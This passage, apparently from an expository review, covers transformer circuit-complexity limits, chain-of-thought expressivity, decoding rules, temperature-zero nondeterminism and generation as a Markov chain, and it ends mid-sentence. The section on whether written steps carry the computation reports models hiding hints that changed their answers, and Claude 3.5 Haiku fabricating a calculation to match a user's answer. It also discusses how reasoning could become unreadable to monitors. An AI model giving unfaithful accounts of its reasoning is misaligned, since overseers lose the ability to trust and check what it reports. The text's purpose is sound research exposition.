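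With two cups, the problem is in TC⁰. The cups end up exchanged if the number of swaps is odd, so a circuit only has to count the swaps. With five cups, a circuit can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so ten rounds are enough for 1,024 swaps. There are 120 possible rearrangements of five cups, so each round needs only a small, fixed depth, which puts the problem in NC¹.

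Barrington proved in 1986 that tracking five cups through a sequence of swaps is also one of the hardest problems in NC¹. Any problem in the class can be translated into a question about a sequence of rearrangements of five items, and each rearrangement takes at most four swaps. If TC⁰ circuits could track five cups, TC⁰ would equal NC¹, which most complexity theorists doubt. The argument fails for four or fewer cups because their rearrangements have a simpler algebraic structure.

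### Why one pass stays within TC⁰

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that TC⁰ circuits can do everything a transformer does in one pass, provided that its depth is fixed and its numbers have at most about $\log n$ bits. That is enough precision to name any position in the input. They build the circuit as follows:

1. A function of $c\log_2 n$ bits has only $n^c$ possible inputs. A circuit can have one AND gate for each of them and one OR gate for each bit of the output. Counting the NOT gates, this takes a depth of three and polynomially many gates. For a context of 1,000 tokens and $c = 2$, it takes about a million AND gates.
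2. One such circuit at each position computes the embedding.
3. For each attention head, similar circuits compute the scores for all pairs of positions at once. The head must then add up $n$ scores to normalise them, and later $n$ weighted values. These sums need majority gates, but their depth $a$ does not depend on $n$.
4. Another circuit of depth three at each position combines the outputs of the heads and applies the MLP.

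For $L$ layers, the total depth is

$$3 + (9 + 2a)L.$$

With 50 layers this is $453 + 100a$, whether the prompt has a hundred tokens or a million. Merrill and Sabharwal also show that a simple program can generate these circuits. In *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$*, Chiang (2024) later extended the bound to precision far beyond anything practical, so more exact arithmetic would not remove the limit.

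If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no single transformer of this kind can follow five cups through lists of every length. The limit arises because transformers process all positions in parallel, which also makes them fast to train. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any equally parallel architecture would have similar limits.

The limit is tighter if the number of bits stays constant as the input grows. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that one pass then stays within AC⁰. The reason is that rounding can erase small additions. With three significant binary digits, for example, 8 + 1 = 9 rounds back to 8, so a running count of ones stops at 8. Such a network can't tell whether a long input has an odd or even number of ones, so it fails even with two cups. Real hardware uses a fixed number of bits, usually 16 or 32. But 20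 bits are enough to number a million positions, so logarithmic precision is still a reasonable model for inputs of practical length.

### Writing down the order of the cups

The problem becomes easy if the model writes the new order after each swap. To write the next order, it only has to find the last one it wrote and the next swap in the list, then apply the swap, which a network of fixed depth can do. The written order then becomes input to the next forward pass, so the calculation can use all the layers again.

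Li and colleagues generalize this idea to simulate any Boolean circuit with a transformer of constant depth and precision, computing one gate per written token. The vector for each position encodes the type of the next gate and the positions of its two inputs. Attention retrieves the two input values, the MLP combines them, and the model writes the result.

They also trained small transformers in three ways to combine long sequences of rearrangements of five items. In the first, the network had to give the answer immediately. In the second, it wrote every intermediate result before the answer. In the third, training also included the correct intermediate results as targets at the input positions, but the network could not write them down and read them back. This version tests whether written steps help only because they provide more training information.

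On the rearrangements, only the networks that wrote their steps did well. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly around 20%, about the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5, even with the extra targets. On addition modulo 7, which is in TC⁰ and so can be solved in parallel, the extra targets helped shallow networks do well on sequences of moderate length.

### How much each number of steps adds

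Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, classify problems by how the number of written tokens grows with the input length $n$. The table combines their results with those of Li and colleagues, all for transformers with logarithmic precision.

| Written steps | What transformers can solve | Five cups, any number of swaps |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | No, if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
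| About $\log n$ | Only problems in TC⁰, for fixed-point numbers | No, if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| About $n$ | All regular languages, and some other problems that take at most about $n^2$ time | Yes |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly P | Yes |

A logarithmic number of steps adds so little because it allows few enough texts for a circuit to test them all in parallel. With a vocabulary of two tokens and $n = 1{,}024$, for example, there are 1,024 texts of ten tokens. The circuit keeps the one in which every token is what the transformer would have written next. Merrill and Sabharwal had proved a weaker limit for this case, that the model can solve only problems that need a logarithmic amount of memory.

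Regular languages are the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise by reading the input once. Tracking the order of the cups is an example, with one state for each of the 120 possible orders.

To solve any problem in P, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. Each written token records one step: the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The hard part is finding the tape symbol at the machine's current location. The transformer adds up the moves so far to get the location, finds the last step at which the machine was there, and reads the symbol the machine wrote then.

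Attention computes averages, so it gives the sum of the moves divided by the number of tokens so far. A location of 3 appears as 3/10 at position 10 and as 3/12 at position 12, so a head that matches equal numbers would miss the match. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation. The network represents a location $x$ at position $i$ as the vector $(x/i,\, 1/i,\, -x/i,\, -1/i)$, scaled to length 1. For $x = 3$, this gives $(3, 1, -3, -1)/\sqrt{20}$ at every position.

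In the other direction, an ordinary computer can run polynomially many forward passes in polynomial time, so the transformer can't solve any problem outside P. Li and colleagues arrive at a larger class of problems because they allow a different network for each input length.

These upper limits also hold for ordinary attention, but the constructions that reach them assume a modified transformer. Each head must divide its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions and give none to the rest. Each position must attend only to earlier positions, not to itself. The network must also be able to normalise part of a vector separately.

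Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, show that more steps keep adding power. For any reasonable number of steps $r(n) \ge n$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\text{CoT}(r(n)) \subsetneq \text{CoT}\big(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}\big),$$

where $\text{CoT}(r(n))$ is the set of yes-or-no problems that transformers can solve in about $r(n)$ steps. Some problems therefore need more than $n$ steps but no more than $n^{1.01}$. Unlike the result for the cups, this one needs no unproved assumption, because it rests on a classical theorem that Turing machines can solve more problems when they have more time.

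Turing machines and transformers can simulate each other, but not efficiently enough to transfer that theorem directly. Simulation alone shows only that $r^9$ steps are more powerful than $r$. To sharpen this result, Le and colleagues assume for contradiction that $r$ and $r^{1+\varepsilon}$ steps are equally powerful. By lengthening inputs with blank symbols, they show that $r^{1+2\varepsilon}$ steps would then be no more powerful than $r$. Repeating the argument eventually extends this to $r^9$ steps, which contradicts the simulation result. Their theorem shows that some problems need the extra steps, but it doesn't identify everyday tasks that do.

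### Blank tokens and repeated layers

Written steps are slow because the model must finish one before it can start the next. A faster alternative is padding, in which blank tokens such as dots are added to the end of the prompt and the model processes them all in parallel. The blanks give the network more positions to work in, but no more depth. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proved that transformers with polynomially many blanks can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. So if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, padding doesn't help with the cups.

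Repeating a block of layers helps because it adds depth without adding parameters. If the number of repetitions grows like $\log n$, a padded transformer can solve everything in NC¹ and more. It could follow the cups by combining the swaps in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, with one repetition for each round. With $(\log n)^d$ repetitions, these transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC$^d$, the version of TC⁰ whose depth grows at that rate.

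Theorems about transformers often depend on small modelling choices, so it is unclear how well they apply to real networks. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, found that most of these choices stop mattering with padding. Softmax attention and its idealised version can solve the same classes of problems, and so can narrow and wide networks, as long as each position has enough bits to encode where it is. Precision and depth still matter. Constant precision gives exactly AC⁰ and logarithmic precision gives exactly TC⁰, but precision beyond that adds nothing. Some of these equivalences let the network's parameters depend on the input length, whereas a trained model uses the same parameters for inputs of every length.

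Being able to revise its text can also make a model more powerful. *LED* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares language models that fill in masked tokens in any order with models that can repeatedly rewrite their tokens. The masked-token models stay within TC⁰ when they use a logarithmic number of steps and blocks of fixed size. The models that rewrite tokens can solve every problem in NC¹ if they make polynomially many revisions.

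### Programs and logical formulas

A circuit with millions of gates is hard to read. In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. One operation selects positions by comparing queries and keys, another averages values over the selected positions, and the rest act on each position separately. A program for two cups could select every position, average a variable that is 1 for a swap and 0 otherwise, multiply the average by the sequence length to count the swaps, and test whether the count is odd. This takes one attention operation and a few MLP-style steps.

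Logical formulas can also replace circuits. For instance, the formula

$$\exists i\,\big(Q_a(i) \wedge \forall j\,(j > i \rightarrow \neg Q_b(j))\big)$$

is true of a text if some token $a$ has no $b$ after it. Formulas of this kind, with some arithmetic on positions, define exactly the problems in AC⁰. Adding a quantifier that means "for most positions" gives TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal used this equivalence in their proof about padding. A formula with $k$ variables has $n^k$ possible assignments of positions to variables, so they use one blank token for each assignment and one layer for each level of nesting.

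Weaker transformers correspond to weaker logics. If each head attends to a single position and the network has no position encodings, the transformer recognises exactly the star-free languages, according to work by Yang and others that Kolaitis and Sengupta review. These are the patterns that can be defined by formulas that compare the order of positions but can't do arithmetic on them. They don't include "an even number of swaps", so such a transformer can't keep track of even two cups being swapped.

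Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, characterise the original two-part architecture with fixed-precision numbers and no position encodings. This architecture can recognise that a text contains exactly five of some token, but not that it contains more $a$'s than $b$'s. Reordering the input never changes its answer, so it can't track the cups, where swapping 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 gives a different result from making the same swaps in the reverse order. Generating more tokens doesn't help either. If the output never ends, it eventually repeats a cycle in which no token occurs twice. Written steps therefore let the network compute more only if it can keep track of where tokens are in the text.

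### What the theorems leave out

These theoretical limits apply to inputs of unbounded length, so a fixed network can still solve long instances. If each layer combines swaps in pairs once, 20 layers are enough for about a million swaps, more than most context windows can hold. These limits therefore don't explain why the networks of Li and colleagues failed on much shorter sequences. More likely, training didn't produce this solution, or the shallowest networks had too few layers for it.

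The theorems also require a correct answer on every input, but a model that is right 95% of the time may be good enough in practice. The positive results about written steps use parameters chosen by hand and assume that the model never makes a mistake. In a real model, even rare mistakes add up over a thousand swaps.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that training can find at least one such solution. They studied a one-layer transformer without position encodings on problems in which a state changes step by step. Trained by gradient descent on examples with written steps, the transformer learned to solve short versions of these problems, including ones like tracking one cup as five are shuffled. This is the first proof that training finds a solution to a problem believed to lie outside TC⁰.

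How well the networks handled longer problems depended on the type of change. If a six-position dial moves from 2 to 5, only one rotation could have caused it, and networks trained on short problems of this type generalised to much longer ones. With five cups, 24 of the 120 possible rearrangements move a given cup from position 2 to position 5. Irrelevant steps in the prompt can therefore resemble the right one, and the network's attention spreads over them. On these problems, the networks generalised only to a constant multiple of their training length.

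Huang and colleagues overcame this by having the network train on its own solutions. After training on problems of one length, it could solve problems twice as long, and its written solutions to those became the training data for the next round. They prove that repeating this process reaches the maximum length their model can handle, and they found the same in experiments. But the proof covers a one-layer network trained on artificial text, so it's weak evidence about what large language models learn.

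### Do written steps carry the computation?

A model could write out a series of steps and still get its answer some other way. To test this, researchers can change one of the steps. If they replace the order written after swap 500 with a wrong one and the model continues from it, the final answer should be wrong too. If the answer is still right, the model either corrected the error or didn't depend on that step.

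Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic ran tests like this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut the written reasoning short, inserted mistakes, reworded it or replaced it with filler. The answers depended on the reasoning much more on some tasks than on others, and on most tasks larger models depended on it less. That makes sense if a larger model can solve more of these problems in a single pass.

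Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Wei and colleagues, in which models wrote only a string of dots as long as the reasoning would have been. The models did no better than when they answered immediately. This fits the theory, because a dot doesn't carry an intermediate result into the next pass. However, Pfau and colleagues (2024) trained transformers that used dots to solve two artificial problems, which the same networks couldn't solve without the dots. Those problems were suited to parallel calculation, and the networks learned to use the dots only with specially designed training data. A model can therefore do useful computation that its text doesn't show, but the theorems on padding limit what kind.

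Li and colleagues also cite studies in which few-shot examples with incorrect reasoning still improved models' answers. This suggests that the content of the steps can matter less than expected, but the experiments changed the examples in the prompt rather than the model's own steps. The model may have learned from the examples to write out its reasoning and then reasoned correctly.

Written reasoning can also affect the answer and still be misleading about why the model gave it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favoured a certain answer. In cases where the hint changed the answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. The models could often answer these questions without much reasoning,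 so they had little need to write down how they used the hint.

Lindsey and colleagues saw a similar failure inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it for 5 times a cosine that it couldn't calculate, and told it that the user had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, as if it had calculated it. Its attribution graph showed that it had worked backwards from the user's 4 to get 0.8.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, argues that reading a model's reasoning is a useful but unreliable safety check. One reason it gives is that a transformer has to write down intermediate results when a task needs a long enough series of dependent steps. The theorems support this for problems like the cups, but they don't require the text to be readable. A model could write an unrelated word for each of the 120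 orders and track the cups just as well. Models are likely to use ordinary language at first because they learn from human text, but training that rewards only correct answers doesn't directly reward them for continuing to use it.

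## From probabilities to text

A forward pass gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the program that runs the network then picks one using a method called a decoding rule. Each chosen token becomes part of the context for the next, so a small change in the rule can change the whole text.

### Greedy choice, temperature, top-k and top-p

Suppose the vocabulary contains only A, B and C, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Pure sampling draws a token at random with these probabilities, so it picks A about two times in three. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, which here is A.

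Temperature adjusts how strongly sampling favours the leading tokens. The program divides every logit by a number $\tau$ before applying the softmax:

$$p_\tau(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/\tau}}.$$

At a temperature of 0.5, the three probabilities become 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. At a temperature of 2, they are 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the probability of A approaches 1. Division by zero is undefined, so programs treat a temperature of zero as greedy decoding.

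Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, sets the probability of the rest to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Top-p sampling instead keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability is at least $p$. With $p = 0.9$ and a temperature of 1, it keeps A and B, whose probabilities sum to 0.910, and drops C. Rescaling then gives A 0.731 and B 0.269.

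*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p sampling because no single $k$ suits every context. After "My favourite animal is the", a hundred words might be reasonable, but a $k$ of 40 excludes most of them. After "Barack", one token has nearly all the probability, but the same $k$ admits 39 others that are mostly wrong. Top-p keeps many tokens in the first case and very few in the second.

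Both methods remove the tail of the distribution, the tens of thousands of tokens that each have a tiny probability. Together, these tokens can create a small chance of drawing an unsuitable one at each step, and that chance adds up over a long text.

In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) give a theoretical reason for excluding low-probability tokens when sampling. They prove that discarding tokens below a suitable probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution. The guarantee is modest, since it also allows a token that fits once in a billion cases. They also developed a method without a threshold, based on the softmax bottleneck. The logits for the whole vocabulary come from one much shorter vector, so the network can't produce every possible distribution, which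 limits the errors it can make. This method did better than threshold methods when sampling was close to greedy.

### Why the likeliest text is often poor

Greedy decoding, which chooses the most likely token at each step, does not always produce the most likely text. Suppose a model continues "She lives in" with "the" (probability 0.6) or "New" (0.4). The most likely next token is "city" (0.3) after "the" and "York" (0.9) after "New". Greedy decoding writes "the city", with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, even though "New York" has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

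Beam search reduces this problem by extending several partial texts at once and keeping the most probable ones. Keeping two would be enough to find "New York". For longer texts, the number of possibilities grows too fast for any practical method to guarantee finding the most probable text.

A more probable text isn't necessarily a better one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. It is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are more than $10^{28}$ sequences with 60 heads and 40 tails, so real tosses tend to give roughly 60 heads and practically never 100. Ordinary text also contains many choices that are not the most probable ones, and a text without any of them is unusual.

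Holtzman and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 Large, a base model from 2019 with 762 million parameters. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each decoding rule and compared them with human text. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. They also measured perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the average loss per token in bits. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

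| Text | Perplexity | Repetitive passages |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Top-k, $k$ = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Top-k, $k$ = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Top-k, $k$ = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% |
| Top-p, $p$ = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Greedy decoding and beam search produced text that was far more predictable under the model than human writing, and much of it repeated the same phrases. Pure sampling avoided these loops, but its text was often incoherent. Top-p sampling came closest to the perplexity of human writing and scored best on a measure that combined human ratings with the model's probabilities. It scored only slightly higher than top-k with $k = 640$ (0.97 compared with 0.94), so the results are stronger evidence for cutting off the low-probability tail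 than for a particular way of doing it.

Loops reinforce themselves, since each repetition made the next one more probable for the vast majority of phrases tested, including random ones. Induction heads could plausibly cause this, because they raise the probability of whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared. Beam search also favours short texts, since each additional token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1. When beam search kept 64 or more partial texts, it favoured ending GPT-2's output immediately after the prompt.

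Holtzman and colleagues suspect that larger models won't solve the problem, because people deliberately avoid stating the obvious and human text is therefore never maximally predictable. Their experiment can't confirm this, since it used one small base model and post-training can change the distribution considerably. The problem also depends on the task. In translation, the source text leaves much less freedom in what to write, and beam search has worked well.

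### Different answers at temperature zero

The same prompt often produces different replies even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test on the open model Qwen3-235B. The researchers sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

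All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The two options presumably had almost equal logits, so a tiny numerical difference was enough to reverse their order. After that, the contexts differed, so the later tokens could differ too.

These differences come from rounding. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Computers keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects their results. In one demonstration, adding the same eight numbers in different orders gave 102 different totals.

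According to Thinking Machines, a model's results can vary because the order in which the processor adds numbers depends on how many requests the server processes together. Each processor core can handle a whole sum when the batch is large, but when it is small the software may split a sum among several cores and then combine the parts, which changes the rounding. Users can't see how busy the server is, so the variation looks random to them. A popular explanation is that a graphics processor does many calculations in parallel and adds the results in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines rejects this because a normal forward pass uses a fixed order for a given batch size, and repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gives exactly the same result.

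Thinking Machines wrote versions of these calculations that use the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 replies were then identical. This confirms the explanation for their setup, although different hardware or software can still give different results. The fix also slows generation. On a smaller Qwen model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix, and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention calculation.

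The same rounding errors can disrupt reinforcement learning, where one program generates replies and another uses them to update the model. If the two compute slightly different probabilities, training in effect uses replies from a slightly different model. In one experiment, the reward collapsed partway through training, but not when the researchers corrected for the mismatch or made the two programs agree exactly.

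### Filling in masks instead of writing left to right

Masked diffusion models generate text by filling in masked tokens rather than writing from left to right. During training, a program replaces random tokens with a mask symbol, and the network learns to predict them from the visible ones. Generation starts with a sequence of masks. Each run of the network gives a distribution for every masked position, and the program fills in some of these positions before running the network again. The program can therefore write a text of 1,000 tokens in far fewer than 1,000 runs.

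Filling in several tokens at the same step is faster but can produce words that don't fit together, because the program draws each token independently (Baule, 2026, *Masked diffusion as random sequential adsorption*). Suppose two masks should become either "New York" or "Los Angeles", each with probability 0.5. The network correctly gives "New" and "Los" 0.5 each in the first position, and "York" and "Angeles" 0.5 each in the second. Drawing both at once produces "New Angeles" or "Los York" half of the time. If the program fills in "New" first, the network can give "York" a probability of 1 on the next run.

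For two tokens, the error is their mutual information, the average amount that one reveals about the other:

$$I = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

In the example, each correct pair has a probability of 0.5, but only 0.25 under independent draws, so the error is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. Baule shows that the total error is the sum of the errors at each step, each calculated given the tokens already filled in. The total is zero if the program fills in one token at a time, but then the method loses its speed advantage.

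Baule then solves the problem exactly for sequences in which each token depends directly only on the one before it. A known token separates the text on its left from the text on its right, so errors can arise only between tokens in the same gap. When distant tokens are strongly related, most of the error occurs near the start, when few tokens are known. Filling in only a few tokens in the first steps and more later then reduces the error. For English text, where correlations are short-range, a nearly constant rate is best. These results assume a perfectly trained network, and a model based on neighbouring tokens leaves out much of what connects distant sentences.

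### Generation as a Markov chain

Repeatedly applying any of these sampling rules creates a random process. For ordinary left-to-right models, this process can be described as a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) defines the state as everything in the context window, so the next token can depend on thousands of earlier ones.

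With a vocabulary of $T$ tokens and a window of $K$, the number of states is

$$T + T^2 + \cdots + T^K = \frac{T(T^K-1)}{T-1}.$$

With two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible non-empty contexts. Each step adds a token to the end of the context. If the window is already full, the program also drops the oldest token. The chain can therefore move from 01 only to 010 or 011, and from 010 only to 100 or 101.

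Suppose a model gives the token 1 a probability of 0.3 after 01, 0.6 after 010, 0.2 after 011 and 0.9 after 101. These numbers fill four rows of the transition matrix $Q$, whose entries are the probabilities of moving from one state to another:

| From \ to | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
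| 101 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The other eight columns contain only zeros in these rows. Multiplying the matrix by itself gives the probabilities after two steps. Starting from 01, for instance, the chain reaches 101 with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

The full matrix has 196 entries, of which 28 are nonzero. A real model's matrix is too large to write down. According to Zekri and colleagues, GPT-3's has about $10^{9{,}632}$ nonzero entries, whereas its training text had about $5 \times 10^{11}$ tokens. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) uses a similar construction and points out that only a small subset of these states is meaningful text. Even so, if ten tokens could sensibly follow any context, there would be about $10^{4{,}096}$ plausible ways to fill a window of 4,096 tokens.

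### Does the chain settle down?

The probabilities of a Markov chain's states can approach a stationary distribution, which another step leaves unchanged. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) gives the usual conditions for this in models that predict from a fixed number of earlier tokens. Every context must be reachable from every other, and the chain must not cycle with a fixed period. A unique stationary distribution $\pi$ then exists, and over a long enough run each context appears with the frequency $\pi$ gives it.

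Zekri and colleagues show that a language model with a softmax has such a distribution, because every token always has a positive probability. After $K$ steps, the model has replaced the whole window, so it could have reached any full window from any other. They also bound how quickly the chain forgets its prompt. For $n \ge K$,

$$\big|(Q^n)_{ij} - \pi_j\big| \le (1-2\varepsilon)^{\lfloor n/K \rfloor - 1},$$

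where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest probability of moving from one full window to another in exactly $K$ steps.

At realistic sizes, this bound is too loose to be useful. The probabilities of reaching the $T^K$ full windows sum to 1, so the smallest can't exceed $1/T^K$. In the example with 14 states, $\varepsilon$ is at most 1/8, and at that value the bound falls below 0.01 after 54 steps. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a window of 4,096, $\varepsilon$ is at most about $10^{-19{,}247}$, and the bound stays above one half for more than $10^{19{,}000}$ steps.

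Convergence could be much faster than the bound. A model that gave every token the same probability would reach its stationary distribution after exactly 4,096 steps, but the bound would be just as large. Zekri and colleagues plot the bound for three real language models with $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, which is impossibly large for these models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, even a two-token window limits $\varepsilon$ to at most $4 \times 10^{-10}$.

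The theorem also assumes that generation never stops and that every token always has a nonzero probability. If a program stops at an end token, the long-run state is a finished text. Top-k, top-p and greedy decoding set some probabilities to zero, so the chain may have several separate sets of states and be unable to leave a set once it enters one.

A small experiment by Zekri and colleagues illustrates how such sets arise. They trained a tiny transformer on a sequence of 40 digits in which the next digit is 0 if the last three have an even sum and 1 otherwise. This rule divides the eight full three-digit windows into four closed loops. The windows 000 and 111 each repeat forever, 010 and 101 alternate, and the other four form a cycle. A model that followed the rule exactly could never move from one loop to another. The trained model needed about 300 steps to reach its stationary distribution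 at temperature 1 and about 30 at temperature 2. At temperature 0.2, it had not reached it after a million steps, probably because it so rarely left the loop it was in.

In a 2025 revision of their paper, Zekri and colleagues say that reaching the stationary distribution should send a model into a deterministic loop. But the distribution can stay the same at every step while the text keeps varying, as in a series of fair coin tosses. The evidence also goes against their claim, since lower temperatures slowed convergence in their own experiment, and Holtzman and colleagues found more repetition at lower temperatures. A loop usually means that the chain isn't reaching its other states.

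Sana and Wolf (2026), in *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, find a similar effect of temperature in models that fill in masks. They repeatedly mask a token in a finished text and have the model draw a new one. At high temperature, if tokens have limited influence on each other, the mixing time, which is the number of steps until the text barely depends on the starting text, grows only like $n \log n$ for a text of $n$ tokens. At low temperature, under a different assumption, the time to escape a group of texts with related meanings grows exponentially. Their experiments with real masked models also showed a sharp change between fast and slow mixing.

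### Rephrasing a sentence hundreds of times

Researchers can also observe a chain directly by making whole sentences its states. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, asked models to rephrase a sentence, then gave them only the result and asked again. They used 150 opening sentences each from book summaries, film scripts and news articles. The main tests ran 50 rounds per sentence on GPT-4o-mini and three open models with 7–8 billion parameters.

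With greedy decoding, the models usually began repeating a single sentence or a short cycle of sentences within a few rounds. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Some repetition is inevitable because, if each sentence always leads to the same next one, the first repeated sentence starts an endless cycle.

Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 with a top-p of 0.9 produced many more distinct sentences, but not in every case. Qwen kept alternating between the same two sentences about the prologue. Llama 3.1 8B gradually lengthened its sentence, which by round 50 also included claims that the prologue gave background information and prepared readers for later events. Neither claim was in the original, although the prompt included an instruction to preserve the meaning.

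Geng and colleagues then ran GPT-4o-mini for 500 rounds. The average chain contained 104–163 distinct sentences, depending on the source. In the last 50 rounds, 66–76% of chains still produced at least one new sentence. The researchers counted any change in wording as a new sentence, so these figures don't measure new ideas.

Transition probabilities were estimated from the first half of each chain, with all rarely visited sentences treated as one state. The resulting stationary distribution predicted the second half less well than assuming that each sentence would remain as frequent as before. The chains had therefore not settled after 500 rounds, even though a single sentence is far shorter than a full context window.

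Translating a sentence into another language and back gave similar results. When GPT-4o-mini translated "We begin with a prologue" into French and back, the sentence returned unchanged every time, while another sentence switched between "a mix of emotions" and "a mixture of emotions". Google Translate, which nearly always translates the same input the same way, produced far fewer variants than GPT-4o-mini with sampling. When GPT-4o-mini rephrased whole paragraphs, it seldom repeated a paragraph exactly, but individual sentences often recurred.

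### What else belongs to the state

When Geng and colleagues alternated between two prompts, the probabilities for the next sentence depended on both the current sentence and which prompt came next. The process is still a Markov chain with fixed transition probabilities if the state is the pair $(s, k)$, where $s$ is the sentence and $k$ the position in the schedule of prompts.

Similarly, if a model can use tools to read and edit a file, the state must include the file as well as the context. Two runs can have identical contexts but different files, so the same request to read the file adds different tokens to each context. Including a file of only 1,024 bytes multiplies the number of states by about $10^{2{,}466}$, the number of possible contents of the file. A fact that has dropped out of the context window can also return when the model reads the file again, so replacing every token in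 the window no longer removes all effects of earlier text.

If the files can grow without limit, the state space is infinite and the convergence theorem of Zekri and colleagues no longer applies. With web searches, other people change the pages between searches, so a complete state would have to include the web and whatever causes it to change. Even without tools, server load can affect the next token at temperature zero. A description based on the context alone can treat that effect as additional randomness, but its transition probabilities then change with the server's traffic.

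## Which outputs a prompt can reach

A user who wants a particular reply from a language model can usually change only the prompt. Control theory is the mathematics of what can be achieved in systems, such as aircraft and power stations, that engineers can influence only through certain inputs. Applied to language models, it treats the model as the system, the prompt as the input and the generated text as the output. The review *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes prompting as one of three ways to steer a model, alongside editing its parameters and changing its internal vectors.

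### States and reachable sets

Consider a cart on a straight track. Its state consists of its position $p$ and speed $v$, and the input $u$ is a push. At each step,

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + v_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + u_t.$$

The reachable set contains every state that some series of inputs can produce from a given start. If the cart starts at rest at position 0, a push of 3 followed by a push of −2 brings it to position 3 with speed 1, so that state is in the reachable set. Two suitable pushes can take the cart from any state to any other, so its reachable set always contains every state, and engineers call such a system controllable.

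Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, adapt these definitions to text. The state $x_t$ is the whole sequence of tokens so far, and each step adds one token:

$$x_{t+1} = \begin{cases} x_t + u_t & \text{if the user supplies a token } u_t,\\ x_t + x' & \text{otherwise, with } x' \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x_t).\end{cases}$$

Here the plus sign means "followed by". The output is the last $r$ tokens. An output is reachable from a text $x_0$ if some prompt makes the model generate it, not counting the trivial case in which the user writes the output directly into the sequence. In the experiments the prompt comes before $x_0$, as a system prompt comes before a conversation. With greedy decoding, the outputs reachable with at most $k$ prompt tokens are

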